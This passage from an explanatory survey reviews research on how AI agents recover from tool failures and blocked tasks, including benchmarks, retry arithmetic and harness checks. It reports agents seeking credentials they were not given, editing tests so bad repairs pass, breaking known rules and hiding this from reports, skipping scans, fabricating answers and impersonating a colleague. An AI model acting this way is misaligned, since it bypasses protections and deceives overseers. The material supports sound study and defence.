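An agent that looks for another route can do damage when no permitted route exists, because it may waste time or try things that nobody authorised. It can also do damage by finishing the job through a route that leaves out a protection, such as the scan in the report-upload example. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in simulated environments, but *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) also reviews cases that AI developers disclosed in 2026, in which agents went beyond their approved limits and reached real systems.

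### When does an agent have enough evidence to stop?

Chen and colleagues built a benchmark called ImpasseBench to study agents that have no permitted way to complete a task. They took 102 software-repair tasks and introduced twelve kinds of fault into the environment. Six are persistent barriers, such as a source folder that the agent has no right to change. Three prevent the agent from testing its repair, so it should save the repair and report it as untested. Two are temporary and clear after one or two failed calls. In the last, the reported bug is already gone, and the agent should say so. Because the benchmark includes both temporary and persistent faults, an agent will fail some tasks if it always stops at the first error or if it never stops.

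Agents run into a barrier at different points in their work, so a fixed step number would be a poor test of whether they stopped in time. For each fault, the researchers wrote a card listing the evidence that should settle the matter. Ordinary software then compares every call and result in a run with the card, which the agent never receives. For most faults, the evidence is sufficient at the first step *t* where

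*q*(*t*) = [*F*(*t*) ≥ *k*] · *D*(*t*) · *R*(*t*) = 1

The bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. *F*(*t*) is the length of the longest run of consecutive matching failures up to step *t*, and *k* is the number the card requires. *D*(*t*) becomes 1 once a result has revealed the cause. *R*(*t*) becomes 1 once the agent has tried any recovery the card requires, and equals 1 from the start if the card requires none.

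For the locked folder, a refused edit counts as the failure. Either a listing that shows another user owns the folder or a refused attempt to change the permissions establishes the cause. If a software package is missing, the agent must also have tried to install it. For a lost connection, the card requires three failures in a row, because the temporary version of this fault returns the same error twice and then recovers.

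Retrying is useful at first because it helps distinguish temporary faults from persistent ones. If one in five faults of some kind is persistent, and each retry clears a temporary fault half the time, then the probability that a fault is persistent after *n* failed retries is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5ⁿ). This probability is 20% before any retry, 50% after two, 89% after five and 99.6% after ten, so a fortieth retry is nearly useless. Direct evidence, such as a refused permission change, can settle the question much faster.

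Chen and colleagues' rule shows only that the agent's own record contains good reasons to stop. They do not claim that repair is impossible once the evidence is sufficient.

### What agents did after that point

The study ran eight model configurations with and without a tool for asking a person to help, which produced 19,371 usable runs. Without the tool, 98.6% of the runs with a persistent barrier reached sufficient evidence, on average at about step 7.5. The agents then made another 38.9 calls on average. Only a fifth of the runs ended within ten steps after that, and a third used the full 80-step budget. The budget was enough for normal work, since 98.5% of runs with no fault or a temporary one finished within it.

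Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both over-persisted when the connection was lost for good, each making more than seventy further calls on average. About 79% of Kimi's calls exactly repeated an earlier one, compared with 6% of Haiku's, so a harness that blocks identical retries would have stopped most of Kimi's wasted calls but hardly any of Haiku's.

Some agents also made unsafe requests. The researchers wrote rules to detect attempts to obtain credentials the agent had not been given, and changes to existing tests that would make a bad repair look good. They counted a request even if the environment refused it. Without the help tool, 3.8% of runs under persistent barriers contained at least one unsafe request, and every request they detected came after the evidence was sufficient.

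That timing is less surprising than it sounds, because an agent has little reason to go round a barrier before meeting it, and sufficient evidence usually arrived within the first tenth of the budget. Comparing runs with different faults is more informative. The rules flagged no unsafe requests in the 2,448 runs without the tool that had either no fault or a temporary one, which suggests that, at least in this benchmark, agents made these requests when they were stuck.

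Chen and colleagues attribute over-persistence to training that rewards agents for finishing tasks, but they did not vary the training. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) varied the harness instead. They gave 12 open models office tasks, set in seven fictional organisations, that the agent could finish only by breaking a rule. In the persistent version, the harness told the agent to see the task through and sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early.

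Persistence raised the share of runs that broke a rule from 32.2% to 43.6% when the rule was in an internal document, and from 4.7% to 8.5% when the user had stated the same rule in the instructions. Half of the additional violations happened before the harness had sent the agent back, so the instruction to keep going was enough to cause those. Agents rarely broke a rule because they had missed it. In 98.3% of the document-rule violations under persistence, a tool had already displayed the rule, and in most of a sample that another model judged, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it.

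With persistence, GLM 5.3 broke the document rules in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%. The six models with the most violations each disclosed at most 9 of their 19 or 20 sampled violations, so a manager who relied on their final reports would have missed most of them.

These percentages don't estimate how often agents break rules in ordinary offices, because Lee and colleagues made every approver unavailable, gave the agent no way to contact one, and left stopping as the only acceptable outcome. They also used only one harness and no proprietary models. But their experiment shows that developers can increase this kind of harm just by telling an agent not to give up.

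### Giving agents a way to hand over the problem

The help tool in ImpasseBench ends the run and sends a person a ticket with fields for what is blocking the work, the evidence, what the agent tried, what help it needs and when work can resume. Chen and colleagues compared runs on the same task with and without the tool, using the 4,271 pairs in which both runs reached sufficient evidence.

With the tool, the harness cut off 6.7% of runs, down from 34.0%. The average number of calls agents made after reaching sufficient evidence fell from 38.9 to 17.5, and the share of runs with an unsafe request after that point fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. The agents reached sufficient evidence no sooner than before, so the improvement came from how they acted once they had it.

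Even without the tool, agents could end the task and mark the repair as unverified. The tool came with an instruction to use it for persistent problems with the environment, which made it clear that handing over was acceptable. The researchers did not test the instruction alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement required a new tool.

The table covers all runs with a persistent barrier, and the arrows show the change when the tool was added. The last column gives the share of each model's tickets that contained enough information for a person to act.

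| Model | Runs the harness cut off | Runs with an unsafe request | Runs that filed a ticket | Tickets with enough information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% → 0% | 4.1% → 0% | 90.8% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0% → 0% | 0.4% → 0% | 93.7% | 92.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% → 0.5% | 4.2% → 0% | 93.7% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48.8% → 12.2% | 18.0% → 4.4% | 82.0% | 76.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% → 25.8% | 0.6% → 0.9% | 68.9% | 59.9% |
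| Kimi K2.5 | 87.1% → 13.8% | 3.3% → 0% | 82.0% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 0.6% → 0.4% | 0% → 0% | 49.4% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.6% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 19.7% | 86.9% |

Over-persistence did not simply follow coding ability. The two GPT-5.6 models solved the most tasks when nothing was broken and never ran out of steps. The two Qwen models solved the fewest, but they did not often run out of steps either. They usually ended the task and marked it as unverified.

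The fall in unsafe requests is hard to interpret because unsafe requests are connected to long runs. In one recorded run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had sufficient evidence at step 13 and made its unsafe requests at steps 69 and 74. With the tool, it handed the same task over at step 43. Across all its runs, the tool roughly halved Flash's later calls and cut its unsafe runs to a quarter. The tool may have changed which actions the model chose, or it may only have removed the late steps in which bad choices were most likely. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't separate the two explanations.

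The tool also caused some agents to give up too early. In the condition where the connection failed twice and then recovered, ten of 816 runs handed over without a repair, nine by GPT-5.6 Terra and one by Kimi. In all ten, the first failure came while the agent was trying to edit a file. Fourteen other runs by these two models hit the same failure but carried on. All fourteen produced a repair, and eight repairs passed the tests.

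Ten early handovers in 816 runs is a rate of 1.2%, while the tool kept about 27% of runs with persistent barriers from using up their budget. Temporary faults of this kind would have to be more than twenty times as common as persistent barriers before the early handovers it caused outnumbered the exhausted budgets it prevented. But these figures are averages across models, so they are not much use to a company that runs only one. Terra never ran out of steps without the tool, so it had less to gain, and it handed over too early in nine of 102 runs with the temporary connection fault. Its success rate across both temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%, although the drop could be due to chance.

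### A monitor in the harness

Some models hardly used the tool. Chen and colleagues therefore added a monitor to the harness and tested it with Qwen3-Coder 30B, which had filed the fewest tickets. The monitor is ordinary software that looks for certain combinations of results, such as a refused edit, a listing that shows another owner, and a refused change of permissions, all for the same file. When it finds one, it adds a message that puts these facts together, prompts the agent to consider what work remains possible, and offers a partly completed ticket. The agent can ignore the message.

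The test covered 102 tasks that had not been used to develop the monitor, with five kinds of persistent barrier. When an agent filed a ticket, a script removed the barrier and the agent continued with its remaining steps. The monitor raised the share of runs in which the agent filed a ticket from 16.3% to 42.5%, and the share that ended with a successful repair from 7.6% to 21.8%.

This suggests that the model had often failed to connect pieces of evidence scattered through its history. But the experiment tested the message and the partly completed ticket together, so the ticket may have helped too. The script also fixed the right thing at once, so a company whose staff answer tickets the next morning would benefit less from the same change.

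The benefit depended heavily on the type of barrier. When the agent could not change the source folder, tickets rose from 4 to 79 out of 102 and successful repairs from 2 to 43. When the connection was lost, tickets fell from 62 to 59 and successful repairs from 32 to 26. The monitor sent no reminders about lost connections, because a series of connection errors doesn't show whether the outage is temporary. Over half of all runs with a barrier still ended without a ticket.

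The monitor also missed a preset target on 149 tasks with no fault. The observed success rate was not supposed to fall, and the statistical lower bound on the change had to be better than −3 percentage points. The success rate fell from 50.3% to 49.0%, and the lower bound was −10.7 points. The monitor probably did no harm, since it sent no reminders in these runs and the model's random variation could easily explain the difference. But the experiment was too small to rule out a meaningful loss.

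The monitor also did not clearly make agents more honest about their testing. Before any handover, the number of runs in which the agent claimed to have verified a repair without good evidence fell from 13 to 5 out of 510. With the resumed work included, the number rose from 22 to 32, though this increase could be chance.

### Can a person use the ticket?

An agent that stops in time can still leave extra work for someone else. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Terra rate 3,149 tickets from the runs with persistent barriers, without telling it which model had written each one. It rated 74.1% as containing enough information for a person to act and the rest as needing some clarification.

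Nearly all the tickets fully described the barrier, the help needed and the condition for resuming work, but only 64.3% fully described the agent's own progress, including what it had changed, what remained to be done and whether it had tested anything. This is a serious gap for a person taking over a half-finished repair, who might repeat the agent's work or trust an untested change.

Terra gave its own tickets the highest share of good ratings, perhaps because they were better or because it scores its own style of writing higher. No one measured whether people would agree with its ratings. Terra received only the task and the ticket, so its ratings measure how complete a ticket looked, not whether it was true.

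A handover also needs more than a complete ticket. *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough*, the health care study, lists what an escalation needs to avoid shifting the burden onto someone else. The list includes a particular recipient, a concrete request and evidence, but also a continuing duty for the agent and confirmation that the recipient has taken over. In the main ImpasseBench experiment, the run ended as soon as the agent filed its ticket, so nobody confirmed that they had taken over.

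### Recovering without the protection

In ImpasseBench, a persistent barrier stops the work itself. When a protective step fails, an agent may still be able to finish the work by skipping that step. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) studied such failures in *The Detour Is the Danger*, using seven models and twelve tasks. Depending on the task, agents had to back up a file before changing it, scan a file and confirm authorisation before uploading it, or check access rights before querying a database. The researchers ran each task with no fault, with random faults and with a fault in the protective service. They judged the results by the files, uploads and queries the agents produced, not by the agents' own accounts.

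| | No fault | Random faults | Fault in the protective service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended normally | 251 | 247 | 249 |
| Agent acted without the protection | 33.5% | 37.2% | 49.4% |
| Agent dropped the protection after a fault | – | 9 runs (3.6%) | 41 runs (16.5%) |

In 39 of the 50 runs where an agent dropped a protection after a fault, it still completed the task.

Recovery was not the main reason for missing protections, however. Agents acted without a protection in a third of the runs where nothing had failed, and faults made this problem worse. Even when the protective service failed, agents dropped a protection after a fault in only about a third of the unprotected runs. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, never did so, but only because it skipped the protection from the outset in 25 of its 36 runs with a failing protective service.

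The figures of 41 and 9 don't compare the effects of equal numbers of failures, because random faults were less likely to affect a step the agent needed. Models also varied widely. When a protective service failed, Qwen Plus's rate of unprotected action rose by 58.3 percentage points compared with runs without a fault, while DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 of its runs.

In a second experiment with four models and 1,296 runs, Ma and colleagues varied how long the fault lasted and what the agent learned about it. DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped the protection in 7 of 36 runs when the service failed once before recovering, 16 when it failed twice and 20 when it failed three times. Qwen Plus showed no such trend, with 13, 10 and 11 out of 36. All 11 of its losses in the three-failure condition came after the first failure, so those runs never reached a third attempt.

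Clearer information about the failure did not reliably help. Agents dropped the protection about equally often whether the service reported that the step had failed, that it was incomplete or that its status was unknown. In 68 runs, a tool correctly reported that the protection was not in place, and the agent still planned an unprotected action. Every loss came from a new response that the model produced after receiving the report of the fault, not from calls the agent had already queued when the fault occurred.

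This complicates the ImpasseBench result that showing Qwen3-Coder 30B the evidence made it ask for help more often, because in these runs the evidence was already plain. One possible reason for the difference is that an agent facing a locked folder can't complete the repair, while an agent with a broken scanner can still upload the report.

### Broader tools and invented answers

An agent can also recover by using a more powerful tool than the job needs. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 544 simulated tasks with six tools each. Any of the six could do the job, but three had broader access or authority than necessary. For a question about a meeting, for example, one tool might read only the calendar and another the company's whole workspace. The researchers made the narrower tools fail with temporary errors, such as a lost connection, and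 counted the cases in which the agent used a broader tool before trying all the narrower ones.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of cases, and the rates ranged from under 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B. GPT-5.2 picked a broader tool immediately in 5 cases, after trying one narrower tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

Yang and colleagues treat every narrower tool the agent has not tried as a sufficient alternative. That is true by design, but an agent that has had connection errors from two tools has some reason to expect one from the third. Using a broader tool also broke no rule, because the agent had permission to use all six. The harm is indirect, since a mistake with a broader tool can affect more files and more people.

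Sometimes an agent replaces the missing result with an invented one. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* covers 2,100 runs by four agents, in which researchers injected faults into tools such as a file system and a database. Depending on the agent, 6% to 26% of runs ended with a wrong answer presented as fact. Invented answers were most common when a tool returned only part of the data, occurring in up to 38% of those runs. When a tool refused a request outright, agents usually admitted failure. This fits the earlier finding that agents notice loud faults more reliably than quiet ones.

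In that study, a monitor that checked answers against the tools' actual output and flagged errors for the agent to correct reduced invented answers from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs. It also raised the share of correct recoveries from 45.6% to 56.3%. Removing the agents' step-by-step reasoning increased invented answers by 8.3 percentage points, so reasoning seems to offer some protection.

### Checking conditions at the moment of effect

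Ma and colleagues base their remedy on the observation that a safe recovery need not repeat the original steps. If the usual backup service is down, the agent can protect a file just as well by copying it with another tool before changing it. If it makes the copy afterwards, the original contents are lost. The agent has still used the same tools and produced a backup file, so checking its actions against a list of required tools would not distinguish the two cases.

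They therefore attach conditions to effects, such as a file leaving the company, and have the harness check them just before each effect occurs. Developers write the conditions in advance. For an upload, somebody must have authorised the destination, and an accepted scanner must have passed the file in its current form. The harness records evidence as the agent works and ties it to a particular version of the file and a particular destination. When the agent tries to act, the harness works out

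*U* = {conditions that apply to this action and lack valid evidence now}

and allows the action only if *U* is empty.

Suppose the agent is authorised to send the report but the scanner is down. The authorisation still counts, but the scanning condition is unmet. Switching to a different upload tool doesn't help, because the condition applies to every upload of the report. If the agent finds an accepted substitute scanner, the condition is met and the upload can go ahead. If it then edits the report, the scan no longer matches the file, and the harness will refuse the upload until the agent rescans the file. The agent can still choose its route, and the harness never has to judge its reasons.

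Ma and colleagues tested this in 864 runs with four models, with and without faults, under three arrangements. The first had no enforcement. The second refused unprotected actions with a general message. The third refused them too, but told the agent which conditions were unmet and how to recover. In the runs with faults, the first three calls to the protective service failed.

Agents lost the protection in 97 runs without enforcement and in none of the 576 scheduled runs with it. As the researchers note, a check that works properly and covers every relevant action should prevent all losses. The result is therefore evidence that they built the check correctly for these tasks, not an estimate of how often protection is lost, although the 3/*n* rule would put the upper limit on that rate at about 0.5%. It doesn't show whether actions in a real company might bypass the check.

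The effect on task completion is more informative, because enforcement could have reduced it severely. Under faults and without enforcement, DeepSeek V4 Pro completed all 36 tasks but kept the protection in only 19. GPT-4o mini completed only 9 of 35 tasks when the harness refused unprotected actions without giving guidance, and 21 of 33 when guidance was added. With the same change, DeepSeek Flash went from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. DeepSeek V4 Pro completed nearly everything with refusals alone, and Qwen Plus gained only a little from guidance. All the setups offered the same recovery tools, so guidance mattered because some models did not find the safe route on their own.

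The harness could also test an agent's recovery plan on copies of the files before carrying it out. These trials seem to have contributed little, since agents carried out only 21 such plans in the experiment. Most of the benefit came from the check and from telling the agent what was missing.

The timing of an authority check matters because conditions can change after somebody approves a plan. Ma and colleagues ran 448 scripted cases, some of which changed the agent's authority between approval and action, for example by revoking it. The version of their system that relied on the earlier authorisation stopped none of the 112 actions whose authority was out of date. The version that checked again just before acting stopped all 112 and still allowed the recoveries that had valid authority. No model took part in these cases, so they test the enforcement software, not an agent's judgement.

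The study by Ma and colleagues has limits much like those of ImpasseBench. It used local copies of services and a small set of tasks and conditions the team had written themselves, and several of its models date from 2024 or 2025. The check can enforce only conditions that someone has coded, and only for actions that pass through it. It would not stop an agent from giving a customer an invented balance unless someone had defined that answer as an effect to check.

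## Does the ability to recover make agents harder to bound and predict?

Whether better recovery makes an agent less predictable depends on what one is trying to predict. The check that Ma and colleagues built can stop an unscanned upload because somebody foresaw that failure. An agent that looks for other routes will sometimes find a route that nobody foresaw, so better recovery could make it less predictable.

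### Path, outcome and worst case

The *path* is the sequence of actions an agent takes, the *outcome* is whether it finishes the task, and the *worst case* is the most serious harm it could do along the way. All three are predictable for an ordinary upload script, which stops at the same line whenever the scanner is down. An agent that can wait, switch scanners or write its own scanner has a less predictable path but is more likely to finish. GitHub Next's essay relies on this trade-off when it claims that people can predict that an agent will reach its goal.

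*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently agents behave when they repeat a task. The researchers ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task from τ-bench's airline tests and from GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing and handling files. Agents chose similar types of action from run to run, but in a different order. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they know more ways to solve a problem. The researchers had turned off random word choice where they could, so agents may vary more in ordinary use.

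An agent that takes different paths on different runs is not necessarily faulty. Rabanser and colleagues accept that such variation may suit open-ended creative work, and Hollnagel would expect it wherever conditions vary. But it makes auditing harder, because an auditor's approval of one sequence of actions does not cover a different sequence on the next run.

The researchers measure outcome consistency by averaging (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent solved a given task. A task scores 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails it, and 0.04 if the agent solves it in three runs out of five. Scores were low for all the models, including the newest.

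The average result can still be very steady. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five runs of one setup with GLM-5.1, a mid-range model, on 32 test scenarios. The overall quality score had a mean of 67.3 out of 100 and a standard deviation of less than one point. But the agent passed only 15 scenarios in every run, failed one in every run, and had mixed results on the other 16. A company that handles thousands of requests could forecast its overall results well, while a customer with one request could not tell whether it would succeed. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), about 54% of the variance in scores among genuine attempts came from differences between runs of the same configuration.

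Uncertain outcomes would matter less if agents could identify their own failures. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task. Average confidence matched average success more closely in recent models than in earlier ones. On GAIA, however, the ratings were not noticeably better at separating successes from failures, and for some of the newest models they were worse.

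Retrying does not change the worst thing an agent's permissions allow, since an agent that can delete a database could do so in its first step. But each retry gives the agent another chance to cause that harm. An average score can hide this risk. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would look fine on average.

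A later success cannot undo some kinds of harm. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) calculates bounds on how often an agent picks a suitable tool when some of the options are misleading. In one setup, two retries with error messages raised the upper bound from 0.50 to 0.70. The researchers don't count success on a retry for destructive actions, because a password leaked on the first call remains exposed.

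### A small model of retrying

A little arithmetic shows how the outcome and the risk of harm change together. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, does harm with probability *h*, and otherwise leads to another attempt. The agent reaches attempt number *i* only if every earlier attempt ended in neither success nor harm, which has probability (1 − *s* − *h*)ⁱ⁻¹. Multiplying by *h* and adding up the first *k* attempts gives

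P(harm) = *h*(1 − (1 − *s* − *h*)ᵏ) / (*s* + *h*)

Replacing the leading *h* with *s* gives the probability of success, so the ratio between the two probabilities stays the same however many attempts the agent is allowed. With *s* = 0.30 and *h* = 0.01, there is one harmful run for every thirty successful ones, whether the agent is allowed one attempt or forty.

Problems arise when an agent cannot clear a fault. In that case, *s* = 0 and the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *h*)ᵏ, which approaches 1 as *k* grows, while the chance of success stays at zero. Suppose an agent can clear 80% of faults, with *s* = 0.30, but not the other 20%, and *h* = 0.01 for both groups.

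| Policy | Success | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 24.0% | 1.0% |
| Up to ten attempts | 75.5% | 4.4% |
| Up to forty attempts | 77.4% | 9.2% |
| Up to ten on clearable faults, two on the others | 75.5% | 2.9% |
| Up to forty, with a 10% chance of giving up at each attempt | 58.5% | 3.8% |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real agent. Going from one attempt to ten raises the success rate by 51.5 percentage points and the harm rate by 3.4. Going from ten to forty raises the success rate by 1.9 points and the harm rate by 4.8, which is about two and a half more harmful runs for each extra success.

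The last two rows show why it matters to tell the two kinds of fault apart. An agent that stops early only on faults it cannot clear loses no successes and avoids a third of the harm. An agent that stops equally early on every fault also does less harm than one that makes forty attempts, but it abandons many tasks it would otherwise have finished.

Recovery makes outcomes more predictable on clearable faults. The chance of success rises from 30% with one attempt to 94% with ten, and Rabanser and colleagues' consistency measure rises from 0.16 to 0.79. GitHub Next's claim is right for this kind of fault, though recovery also causes extra harm.

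Bouke published the same formula in a more general form, in which an agent can stop safely as well as succeed or do harm. If an agent facing an unclearable fault stops with probability *g* at each attempt, its long-run chance of doing harm is *h*/(*h* + *g*). With *g* = 0.10, that chance is 9%, whereas an agent that never stopped would be certain to do harm eventually. Bouke also gives the largest number of attempts that keeps the chance of harm below a chosen ceiling. With the numbers above and a ceiling of 5%, an agent may make five attempts at an unclearable fault. It may make any number at a clearable one, where the chance of harm never exceeds 3.2%.

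Some temporary faults are easy to tell from permanent ones. In a follow-up to ImpasseBench, Chen and colleagues had the harness repeat certain failed queries up to twice, after waits of one and two seconds. Retrying cleared every temporary fault it was used on and failed in all 101 runs where the connection was permanently lost. But the benchmark's temporary faults never lasted longer than two failures, and Chen and colleagues warn that two retries may not be enough for longer ones.

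### Where the model is too simple

*The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) found a similar fall in returns in real agent runs. Huang used four recorded runs of one GPT-5 agent on each of 500 software-repair tasks to calculate how retrying failed tasks from scratch would have changed completion and cost. With up to four attempts, the share of completed tasks rose from 59.7% to 70.0%, but the average cost per completed task rose from $0.70 to $1.32. Each additional completed task cost about $3 on the second attempt and about $10 on the fourth.

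Retrying can raise the cost per completion because the tasks left after a failure tend to be the harder ones. If an agent solves half its tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, nine out of ten of the tasks it fails on the first attempt are hard ones. Huang proves that retrying does not change the cost per completion when every task is equally hard and every attempt costs the same. These retries started without any information from the earlier run, so an agent that learned something from its failed attempt might do better.

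Selection also makes it hard to tell whether real failure rates are constant. In statistics, a hazard rate is the chance that something happens at a given moment if it hasn't happened yet, which differs from Leveson's use of "hazard". The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that an agent fails at a constant rate for each minute the task would take a person, which would give each agent a half-life. By 2026 he had concluded that the rate probably declines as the task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that the data behind these claims cannot settle the question because they compare different tasks. The overall rate can fall even if the rate within every task is constant, because agents tend to fail first on the tasks with the highest rates, leaving those with lower rates.

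The retry model behaves in the same way. On the first attempt, 24% of runs succeed, but only about 3% of those still going after ten attempts succeed on the eleventh. Neither *s* nor *h* has changed, but by then nine out of ten of the remaining runs face an unclearable fault. Someone looking only at the totals might conclude that the agent was getting worse. Running the same task many times would distinguish a change in the agent from a change in the mix.

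The rate of harm probably also depends on the kind of fault. OpenAI published figures on an evaluation of 898 tasks, during which agents exchanged messages on an unapproved board. Of these tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and they made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed there. Bouke calculated from these figures that a never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. This ratio measures discussion and is not a harm rate per attempt, but it fits the ImpasseBench finding that agents made unsafe requests when they were stuck.

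If agents did harm only when facing unclearable faults, the retry model would give a harm rate of 1.9% when they are allowed ten attempts on every fault, and 0.4% when they stop after two attempts on unclearable ones. Distinguishing clearable from unclearable faults would then avoid about four-fifths of the harm instead of a third.

The model also overestimates how much persistence helps, because it treats attempts as independent when an early mistake can spoil all the later ones. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The typical error occurred 18% of the way through the run and caused no visible failure for another 67% of it.

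The model also assumes that a success is real. Often an automatic check decides whether the agent has succeeded, and the agent may resubmit its work until the check accepts it. *Bounded Loops* (2026) gives the chance that a defective result gets through as 1 − (1 − *α*)ᵐ, where *α* is the chance that the check wrongly accepts one submission and *m* is the number of submissions. If *α* is 5%, the chance is 5% for one defective submission and 22.6% for five defective ones. The formula assumes that the check's mistakes are independent. If the agent learns from each rejection how to satisfy the check without fixing the defect, *α* will rise. Because the chance of accepting a defect depends on the number of submissions, reliability figures that omit the number allowed are hard to interpret.

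### More routes than anyone can test

An agent with three reasonable options at each of ten steps has 59,049 possible paths, and 1,000 test runs can cover at most 1.7% of them. Engineers who test ordinary software face the same problem, but they can read the branches in the code, whereas an agent makes up some of its branches during the run.

Wang, Wen and colleagues describe one such path. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator. Instead of searching the directory, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", which a tester would probably not have thought to check for. It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

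Testers don't need to cover every path, however, if they can check the effects that matter. A test that detects an unscanned upload, for example, works whichever route the agent took. Combinations of faults are a harder problem. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports tests of 16 models under one complication at a time, such as a faulty tool or a malicious instruction hidden in the data, and then under several together. Unwanted side effects occurred in 1.5% of runs without complications and in 20.0% of runs that combined them. Of the failures in the combined runs, 18.9% appeared in none of the matching runs with a single complication. Some of these may be due to chance, since an agent can fail on one run and succeed on the next, but testing one complication at a time would miss the rest.

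The best general argument for accepting all these routes comes from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. His law of requisite variety, published in 1956, holds that a controller needs at least as much variety in its responses as there is in the disturbances it must cancel out. If the world can produce *D* disturbances, the controller has *R* responses, and different disturbances lead to different outcomes under any one response, then the controller can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below *D*/*R*. For example, if twelve kinds of fault can affect an upload and the harness has three fixed responses, at least four outcomes remain possible. If only one of them is acceptable, the harness can't guarantee it. An agent that can put together new responses has a larger *R*, which lowers this minimum.

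Ashby's argument assumes that one response can't turn different disturbances into the same outcome. Stopping and reporting breaks this assumption, because the result is a late report whichever of the twelve faults has occurred. The law therefore favours an adaptive agent where a company insists on finishing every task, or where the work cannot wait, as in much of health care. Where a late report is acceptable, a simple harness that can stop and report may have enough variety. The law also sets only a minimum for *R*, and unsafe responses, such as uploading without a scan, increase *R* too.

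### What smooth recovery hides

In Resilience Foundations' *Video 7 The Laws of Fluency and Stretched Systems*, Woods uses two laws to explain how successful adaptation can make a system brittle later. The law of fluency is that well-adapted work looks easier than it is, because skilled people deal with the difficulties without drawing attention to them. The law of stretched systems is that people soon use any new capacity to do more work or do it faster, so the system again runs close to its limits.

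Suppose the scanner fails twice a day and the agent recovers each time by waiting a minute. Every report goes out, so nobody hears about the failures until the scanner fails for good. Without the agent, somebody would have complained in the first week. The harness can count the retries, but the company has to treat the count as information about the scanner, even when every upload succeeds.

Recording evidence of an error doesn't ensure that agents act on it. In 72% of the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure became visible, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. In 31% of all the failed runs, something flagged a problem but no response removed the error. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents notice such evidence in time and recover. The language model Claude did all the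 annotation, although human labels for 88 of the runs allowed some outside comparison.

The retry model can illustrate the law of stretched systems. Suppose managers notice that the agent copes well and start sending it harder work, until the share of faults it cannot clear rises from 20% to 40%. With up to ten attempts, success falls from 75.5% to 56.6% and harm rises from 4.4% to 5.7%, although the agent is as good as before. Any safety figure the company measured on the old work would be out of date. The managers might also use the agent's success as a reason to cut the staff who answer its requests for help.

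### Learning from one run to the next

An agent that keeps no memory between runs at least starts each one from the same state. Once it can save notes, write reusable skills or change its own harness, its behaviour also depends on what happened in earlier runs.

The gains can be considerable. In *EMHO* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a second system revised a simulated robot's harness ten times, using records of earlier attempts, while the robot's model stayed unchanged. On tasks not used for the revisions, a robot with a 27-billion-parameter model improved from 66.0% to 75.3% at navigation and from 26.4% to 39.4% at handling objects. After one revision, when a movement was blocked, the harness dropped the rest of the current plan, avoided trying the same direction again and made a new plan from what the robot could now observe. The system learned this recovery behaviour from experience,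 as Hollnagel would recommend.

The figures are somewhat inflated because they are the best scores from all the rounds of revision, including on the held-out tasks. They are also success rates, so they don't measure whether the robot became more or less careful.

### Drift towards a boundary

Jens Rasmussen, the safety researcher whom Leveson follows on this point, modelled how organisations become less safe without anyone deciding that they should. He pictured an organisation's way of working as a point moving in a space bounded by bankruptcy, unbearable workload and accidents. Managers push work away from bankruptcy, and staff look for ways to save effort. Both pressures tend to move the point towards the accident boundary, which is the hardest of the three to locate. Each small move seems sensible because nothing bad follows from it. Safety campaigns push the other way, but usually not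 for as long.

Practitioners have begun to apply the model to AI. The 2026 programme of QCon SF, a software conference, includes a talk by Andrew Hatch, an engineering manager at Cisco ThousandEyes. He points to the pressure to make agents cheaper and give them more work, and asks whether a system can adapt "without silently drifting outside the limits of acceptable behavior". The abstract and interview contain no measurements.

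An agent doesn't fear bankruptcy or get tired, so the pressures inside it must be different. One likely source is how it chooses what to save. Suppose the scanner is down on Monday, and the agent writes a script that searches the report for card numbers. The upload succeeds, so the agent saves the script as its method for scanning reports. On Tuesday the scanner works again, but the agent keeps using the script because it is quicker. By Friday it has skipped the approved scanner in forty uploads without any visible harm. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) calls this pattern procedural drift, in which an agent reinforces a poor way of working, such as a convoluted workaround for a simple request, until it becomes fixed in memory.

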